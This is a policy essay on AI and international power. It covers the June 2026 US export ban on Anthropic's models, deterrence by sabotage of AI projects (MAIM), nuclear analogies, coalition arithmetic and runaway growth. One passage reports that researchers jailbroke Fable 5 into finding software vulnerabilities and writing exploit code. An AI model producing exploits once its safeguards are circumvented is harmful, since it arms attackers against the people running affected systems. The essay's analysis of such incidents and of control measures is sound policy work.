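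Carnegie concedes that the two variables aren't independent. If progress comes mainly from using more compute, it may both be fast and favour the leader, which makes Chokepoint World a more natural combination than the grid suggests. The world may also move from one scenario to another. Carnegie recommends that governments that can't tell which scenario they will face keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. It considers supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future.

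A country has leverage over the leader only if it supplies a product the leader can't easily replace. Forethought, a research group, discusses a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying advanced chips and the United States keeps supplying frontier AI. It notes that the United States might no longer need the chips once it had superintelligence. The proposed remedy is a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal, but it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to that.

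Some advocates of leverage want Europe to combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) says she thinks this would deepen Europe's capture. Integration would make a break more harmful to both sides, so it would improve Europe's bargaining position only if it added more to American losses than to Europe's.

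### Eighteen days in June 2026

At the start of June 2026, American allies seemed to have the access they wanted. Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Canada's government gained access that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger and Soltys, 2026). On 9 June the company released two new versions built on the same underlying model. Selected partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger ones.

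On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, reports that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and called the order a misunderstanding.

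The Commerce Department gave a different account. In its letter, the department cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, based on a copy seen by Bloomberg). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

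The order was legally unexpected. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that companies had relied on its published opinions. The law firm found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country. Foreign customers who had read those opinions had little reason to think their access depended on the Commerce Secretary.

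The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American institutions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too.

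In June, Washington wanted to deny foreign governments the models and sought no concessions from any of them, including Ottawa and London. An alternative supplier also helps in that situation by reducing the damage. On the earlier numbers, a country with no alternative loses about 4.9 (18/365 of 100) in an 18-day cut-off, while a country that can switch immediately and for free to a model worth 80 loses about 1.

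### Why the government lifted the ban

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026), Cody argues that the ban was difficult to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. In Cody's account, it gave OpenAI an advantage and took a defensive tool from Americans, with little gain in security. If the government gave way mainly because the ban was pointless, it would probably have done so whatever Anthropic offered, and a ban on a model with no equal would probably last longer.

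The competing explanation is that Anthropic accepted the government's security terms. If so, we would expect the restrictions to ease as the company makes commitments, trusted users to get access first, and the government to keep the power to reimpose the ban. We would also expect other developers to face similar pressure, even when they have done nothing wrong.

There is good evidence that alternatives existed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

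The trouble for Cody's explanation is timing. The other models were just as available on 12 June, when Anthropic pointed them out, as on 30 June. Something that stayed the same can't by itself explain why the policy changed. The government might simply have needed two weeks to accept the point, but its letters don't read that way. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the 26 June letter cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for releases. The final letter listed three commitments:

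- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for current and future models
- to report malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its word, but he set no criteria for doing so. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reported that unnamed officials had told the company during the talks that the limits would be lifted once it addressed their concerns. The request to OpenAI is consistent with the government wanting a say over releases in general.

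The security terms therefore explain the timing and form of the reversal better, but they were not very demanding. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though this does little for security if Haiku can produce the same code. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, joint research and faster warnings, partly extending work the two had done for nearly two years. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department. The available alternatives may explain why Washington settled for so little, since a ban that added little security wasn't worth a long fight.

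Anthropic had its own reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points to the company's federal contracts and its plans to go public, which open hostility with the administration could have obstructed.

Cody also compares the ban with attempts to control encryption in the 1990s, which failed because anyone could copy published mathematics. A trained model is likewise a file that can cross a border in seconds. The comparison works for open-weight models, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company completely cut off its customers' access within hours.

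The ban also affected Americans, so its short duration is less reassuring for everyone else. Lutnick's first concession restored Mythos 5 to American institutions, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over its return to international partners. If the company had been able to check nationality, Washington could have cut off only foreigners, without American customers pressing it to stop, so a reliable identity check would make the next ban easier to sustain.

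### What allies did next

Allied governments had little to threaten in return. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Even a company in an allied country could lose access because of its ties to China. The same article says the US government had worried about Mythos reaching partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

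Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and renewed calls for European AI sovereignty. In Canada, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, described the order as a "massive wake-up call". Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warned that British companies that build on American models would fall a step behind if such blocks became frequent.

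The policy response was slower. Winter-Levy and co-authors found that by October some governments wanted their own models, others favoured pooling resources or looking for chokepoints, and many had yet to make any serious moves. China's AI cooperation organisation was founded a month after the ban, but Beijing had proposed it a year earlier, so the ban can't be the main cause. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact wouldn't guarantee anyone access to a model.

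The boldest proposal is for allies to become a second supplier. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That annual figure is more than all private investment in American AI in 2024. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that no middle power can match the leaders alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful choice. A joint model would give its members an alternative to the leader's models only if they could trust each other not to withhold access.

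### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily take away an open-weight model that a ministry has already installed, and for many users that matters more than having a frontier model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that African developers choose models based on affordability, access and agency, and that Washington is neglecting the race to spread AI while it concentrates on the frontier.

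June was a weak test of Chinese models as a fallback, because most people who lost Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 instead. Both are American, so a country that switched between them still relied on the same government. The limits on GPT-5.6 showed that Washington could restrict two competing companies at once, so for a foreign buyer worried about Washington, the two companies count as one supplier.

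The ban was also too short to make switching worthwhile. On the earlier numbers, a country that moved to the model worth 80 would have paid 15 to gain about 3.9 over the 18 days. It would have been better off waiting, even with no other model to use in the meantime. A country that had already paid the 15 could have switched the same evening. This is why Spencer Fane advises companies to make their AI vendors show in advance that they can switch to another model.

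How well the Chinese models worked as a fallback depended on the task. Kimi K2.7 could do the work that had prompted the ban, so a frontier model offered almost no advantage for routine software checks. But the Chinese models offered nothing comparable to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that losing it had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The order therefore left the people defending banks and power grids without an equivalent, while some other users had a nearly free substitute.

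The fallback could also get worse. An installed model doesn't improve, and its owner needs chips to run it. Chinese developers could stop releasing their best models, or the Chinese government could tell them to stop. If American companies block distillation, open models may fall further behind.

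## How two or three rival states could balance one another

A second supplier helps a country whose main supplier wants to bargain, but much less against a state that expects to get its way by force. In that case, the argument for rival AI powers rests on the balance of power, the idea that states resist any state that threatens to dominate the others.

Kenneth Waltz gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from each other, so a state that wants to survive has to watch any other state strong enough to conquer it. It can build up its own strength, which Waltz called internal balancing, or find allies, which he called external balancing. A state can do either without believing that balance is good. Britain and Russia had little else in common in 1812, but they became allies because both were fighting Napoleon.

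States don't always balance against a stronger rival, and when they do, they often act late. A weak state may join the strong one instead, and several threatened states may each wait for another to take on the burden of opposing it. European governments needed seven coalitions over 23 years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France for good. States facing a rival with a lead in AI might not have that much time.

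### What a rival has to see and do

China's chip fund is internal balancing, and a joint model built by allied democracies would be external balancing. Both are attempts to match the leader, but a rival that can't do so has other ways to resist.

| Response | What the rival has to see | What it has to do in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | How fast the leader is improving, and roughly how | Get enough chips and talent to stay close | The leader can restrict both |
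| Retaliate | That an attack has happened, and who launched it | Keep weapons that would survive the attack | Does nothing to stop the leader's AI project |
| Sabotage | That a dangerous project is close to succeeding | Disable its data centres, power supply or software first | Could start a war |
| Expose | Convincing evidence of a secret project or planned attack | Persuade other states, or the leader's own public, to act | They may be unable or unwilling |

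Sabotage can work only if a state notices a rival's project, decides what to do and acts before the project succeeds. A state that takes five months to notice, two to decide and three to act can stop a project that needs a year, but not one that needs six months.

The hardest part of balancing a rival's AI programme may be noticing its progress. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. American and British aircraft were able to collect radioactive debris from the test on paper filters, whereas training an AI model leaves no such debris. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses this episode to argue that a rival's AI progress is harder to detect, and points to the surprise in Washington when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and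 capable model in 2025.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for an AI balance is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced it for a world in which states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had superintelligence to itself might gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. Its rivals could not count on its goodwill, so they would threaten to disable any project aimed at sole control of superintelligence before it succeeded. If every leading state knew that its rivals could do this, none would have much reason to pursue such a project.

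Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that threats against rival AI projects would be credible because the projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

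A rival would escalate gradually. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists steps China could take, starting with cyberattacks on training runs, then hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, then launching missile strikes on data centres. At the extreme, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could destroy electronics across the United States.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation where each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of denying a rival the advantage it seeks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That case shows that sabotage can be a real policy, but it is a poor example of mutual deterrence because Iran had no nuclear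 weapons and could not do the same to American facilities.

Taking away the prize may not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme too, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability p. Then:

expected gain from racing = 100(1 − p) − 10

Racing is worthwhile unless p is above 90%. If the saboteur could also inflict a punishment worth 100, the expected gain from racing would be 100(1 − p) − 100p − 10, and a p above 45% would be enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that races anyway, because protecting the project takes money and time, and doing so despite warnings reveals the government's intentions. That is a fair point, but by then the policy has become a series of attacks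 between nuclear powers.

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Unlike a nuclear explosion, the automation of research can increase a little every month. Delaney notes that the United States could expand its computing capacity so gradually that China never had an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguous threats often work, and that a state can use early, limited sabotage to show a rival where the line is. They also dispute David Abecassis's suggestion that a recursion might take only days or weeks, and say most projections put it at months to years. A rival would have a chance to respond over months or years, but almost certainly not within days or weeks.

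The balance also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. This is a strange thing to ask of a company, because foreign agents who can sabotage a laboratory can probably also steal from it.

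Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

- China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- If so, China will attack American projects and delay them by at least six months (60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they are useful because readers can substitute their own. If each were 80%, the result would be 51%.

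A state can sabotage a rival's AI projects without having a strong AI programme of its own. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, since it can't compete in AI any other way. If MAIM works, states with good hackers and missiles can restrain the leader without building a frontier model. That weakens the case for a second AI power as a military check, though sabotage doesn't give other countries an alternative supplier of AI.

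*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Restraint is safer if both sides keep to it, but each would need a way to check that the other was doing so.

### The American nuclear monopoly and its end

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for one state holding a decisive technology alone, and the monopoly gave Washington less control than might be expected. In those years the Soviet Union installed communist governments across eastern Europe, supported a coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The American arsenal was small, with nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to a nuclear attack by overrunning much of western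 Europe.

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international organisation in control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A state trailing in AI would probably be just as suspicious of a proposal from the leader.

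The first Soviet nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, began to make attacking the Soviet Union much more dangerous. In the Korean War, which began ten months later, President Truman kept the fighting out of China partly because he feared a wider war with Moscow. By the later 1950s Soviet weapons could reach American cities, and neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war without intolerable losses.

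The Soviet bomb didn't restrain much else. The United States still fought in Korea and helped overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb rather than settle for a balance, and the American arsenal grew from about 170 weapons in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The bomb didn't make Soviet citizens any freer either, and the population of Stalin's labour camps peaked in the early 1950s.

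Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) points out that these and later arsenals did not end the dominance of the two superpowers. Britain had been a nuclear power for four years when American financial pressure forced it to abandon its invasion of Egypt in 1956. Still, nuclear weapons made all three countries somewhat safer. France was secure enough to leave NATO's military command in 1966, and China survived a period in which both superpowers were its enemies. But the three gained very little influence over what the superpowers did elsewhere.

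### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive advanced AI

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies develop much of it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because these differences show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

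The reviewed proposals take opposite approaches to attacks on AI infrastructure. MAIM would keep the peace by leaving this infrastructure open to attack, while Baum and colleagues suggest that threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist.

The balance of power may depend most on whether a state needs only enough of a capability or more of it than its rivals. A state with a few dozen nuclear weapons that would survive an attack can deter one with thousands, whereas a state with the second-best AI might lose every contest with the state that has the best. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI won't remove the protection that nuclear weapons give. His example is North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population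 and 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now none of North Korea's enemies can safely invade it, however large their economies grow.

To undo nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that it could do either. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its movements at random. If missile defences became almost perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon suggests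 that conflicts between nuclear powers therefore resemble auctions more than wrestling matches, in that the side willing to run the higher risk may win even if it is weaker.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic of a first strike into a formula. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. The prize has to be worth at least:

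V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose a state loses 10 by attacking a rival, and another 1,000 if the attack fails and the rival retaliates. With a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 122 to justify attacking. At 50% it has to be worth 1,020, and at 10%, 9,100. A rival can therefore deter an attack without being sure of surviving it, as long as the attacker can't be confident of success.

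The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this safeguard, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and have no retaliation to fear. Fearon disputes this assumption. If the loser retains working nuclear weapons, D still counts against trying to conquer it.

Fearon's opponents have a better argument about time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If AI finds new ways to track submarines every year, a defender that needs eleven years to build one may not keep up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that a state without a comparable AI base will eventually lose its nuclear deterrent. Many of Fearon's countermeasures, such as decoys and disconnected networks, take much less than eleven years, so the defender's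 position is better than the submarine example suggests. But if AI progress stays fast, a nuclear state would still need to follow frontier AI closely enough to know what it was defending against.

The countermeasures can be dangerous too. Lawfare predicts that states will adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that weaker states that are falling behind might be drawn to automatic launch systems like the Soviet "dead hand".

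Fearon's argument also bears on MAIM. If Chinese leaders trusted their nuclear weapons to protect them, they would have less reason to attack American data centres. Reducing Delaney's first probability from 70% to 30% would cut his overall figure to about 11%. But this depends on what those leaders believe. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter of the same collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if a disarming strike was technically impossible.

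Most states have no nuclear weapons, and those weapons protect a state only against conquest. For example, a nuclear arsenal wouldn't have restored anyone's access to Mythos 5 in June.

### Two powers or three

Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several, because each knows whom to watch and can answer the other's build-up with its own resources. Allies matter less, because neither side's survival depends on them. In 1914 Germany felt it couldn't do without Austria-Hungary, and so followed it into a war. When China broke with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, the two superpowers remained much stronger than anyone else. Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he preferred that to the miscalculations of a system with more great powers.

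This argument only partly applies to AI. The United States and China each know that the other is the rival to watch. But America's position depends heavily on chips from Taiwan, so at least one partner matters far more than Waltz's theory predicts.

Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship, three have three and five have ten. With more relationships, states have more chances to find common interests with one country while they quarrel with another. Each power can also give any single rival only 1/(n − 1) of its attention on average, which is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. An arms build-up by one state alarms each of the others less, because only part of it threatens any one of them.

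The last point may not hold for advanced AI. A tank division on one border can't also be on another, but a superintelligence could threaten every rival at once, so each would have reason to respond to its full capability.

Three rival states may be particularly bad at balancing one another. In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), Randall Schweller argues that the world before the Second World War had three major powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany. Any two of three powers can combine to destroy or rob the third, as Germany and the Soviet Union combined in 1939 to divide Poland and free Hitler to attack in the west. The danger depends on the three powers' relative strength and on whether they want to overturn the existing order.

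Schweller counts a state as a major power only if it has more than half the strength of the strongest state. If strength in AI is measured by compute, only the United States qualifies so far, because China has about a seventh as much.

### When a third power can tip the balance

Suppose states can pool their compute, and whichever side has more than half prevails. With shares of 75%, 15% and 10%, close to those of May 2025, the leader outweighs the other two combined, so neither of them can change the result by joining either side.

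With shares of 45, 35 and 20, any two outweigh the third:

| Coalition | Combined share | Share left outside |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 35 | 80 | 20 |
| 45 and 20 | 65 | 35 |
| 35 and 20 | 55 | 45 |

A country is pivotal if its departure would make a winning coalition lose. Both members of each pair are pivotal, so each country is pivotal twice. The country with 20% therefore has as much power to decide the outcome as the one with 45%.

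A third AI programme therefore gains influence as a coalition partner only after the leader's share of compute falls below half. If South Korea took a few percentage points from China, it would rise in the rankings, but the United States would still need no partner. Recent additions to compute have moved the American share further above half, and many of the other countries with compute are American allies, which makes a coalition against Washington even less likely.

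Equal pivotal power doesn't bring stability. Suppose any two of three countries can win a prize of 100 and divide it between them. An agreement is stable only if each of the three possible pairs already receives at least 100 in total. Adding the three pairs' totals counts every country twice, so the three countries would need at least 150 between them. They have only 100, so the country left out can always offer one member of the winning pair a better deal. Schweller's three-power world has the same weakness, and there the country left out may lose its independence.

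The example treats power as additive, which is reasonable for training large models but less so for nuclear weapons or sabotage, where a state with 2% of the compute might still do enormous damage.

### How two leaders could close the field

Two rivals can also agree to keep a powerful technology from everyone else. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep them from West Germany. In 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the following year. It recognised five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. Hardly any country has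 left the treaty, but the five have not disarmed.

According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers could agree on the treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. By that reasoning, a second AI power might make a cartel possible. A leader can restrict access alone unless it has a serious rival, whose help it would then need.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that states be allowed to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield observes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while goods under nuclear export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. This would make chips easier to control at the source. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the plan wouldn't name a permanent group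 of privileged states, though much would depend on who ran the agency. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Because it builds on American export controls, China would have to accept a system whose first purpose was to hold it back.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, suggest a narrower "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. They think ordinary arms control would fail because inspectors would need to see too many military and commercial secrets.

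The talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced anything like this. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open an official AI dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the end of a two-year freeze. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Before the two leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

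Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides keep to that commitment, neither could use an automatic launch system.

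A warning channel could help preserve a balance between rival states, because a government that learns of an accident from its rival is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will create "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models and set thresholds.

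None of the announced terms limits which other countries may have advanced AI. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, which is the opposite of a joint supply policy. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had advised keeping export controls and access to American models out of the talks. They wanted a modest exchange about shared dangers such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Fearon thinks the two countries may have a common interest in keeping such abilities from terrorists, much as the superpowers came to have one in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. If the two countries ever restrict access together, they will most likely start by denying these abilities to terrorists.

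Other countries could lose access to frontier AI even without an agreement between the United States and China. A month after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to some of China's advanced AI, according to Al Majalla. If both governments restricted access for their own reasons, countries without frontier models would face much the same exclusion as under a treaty, but without any promises in return.

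## Whether a follower can stay close enough to matter

A second AI power restrains the leader only while its models stay close to the leader's. Analysts usually give the distance in months, but if progress is speeding up, the gap in capability can grow while the lag in months stays the same. A government that hears every year that it is six months behind may therefore conclude that its position is stable when it is getting worse.

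### What a lag of six months means

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the gap is:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A follower six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only a sixty-fourth if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio at three months behind | At six months behind | At nine months behind |
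|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 |

The formula needs a measure that can keep doubling, such as the amount of research a country's AI systems can do in a month. A test score won't work, because it stops at 100%.

How large a gap a follower can survive depends on what the leader might do with it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two rival AI systems, the first of which attacks the second as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if:

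time to prepare the attack < lag + time to prepare the defence

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose an attack takes eight months to prepare and a defence takes three. A rival four months behind has its defence ready after seven months and survives, but a rival six months behind is ready after nine, which is too late. Now suppose better AI halves both preparation times, to four months and one and a half. The rival four months behind is ready after five and a half months and loses, although its lag hasn't changed.

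The model leaves out bargaining and assumes that an attack always works against an unprepared rival. Nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike would count as a defence already in place, so the formula is most worrying for states without such weapons.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The leader might not need to attack anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain one by growing faster than everyone else.

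In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this by making growth speed up as an economy gets bigger. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would serve as extra labour and produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

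His equation for each country's output is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. Suppose country A starts with an output of 2, country B starts with 1, and k is 0.1.

| Time | A's output | B's output | Ratio | A's growth rate | B's growth rate |
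|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 100% | 17% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 1,000% | 20% |

B's growth keeps speeding up, but B still ends up with 2% of the combined output. The formula gives A infinite output at t = 5, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth until some physical limit stops it.

In this example each country grows on its own. Real countries trade, so the size of the trading bloc matters more. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if it tried to outgrow everyone alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

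Davidson thinks the United States might reach that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

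No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip equipment before it could produce more chips. Davidson answers that a break would hurt every country. If every country's output fell to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead. If output doubled every year, it would soon recover from a break.

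A bloc formed to outgrow everyone else is also unstable, because it sets a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the rest. If 100 people each control 1% of world output, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. A coalition of two rival states against a third is unstable for much the same reason. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

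He takes copying more seriously. A follower can adopt what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, one published graph made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and those who buy a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

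American companies would want to sell abroad too, because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. If German workers used American AI to learn how to build robots in existing German factories, the robots would be in Germany.

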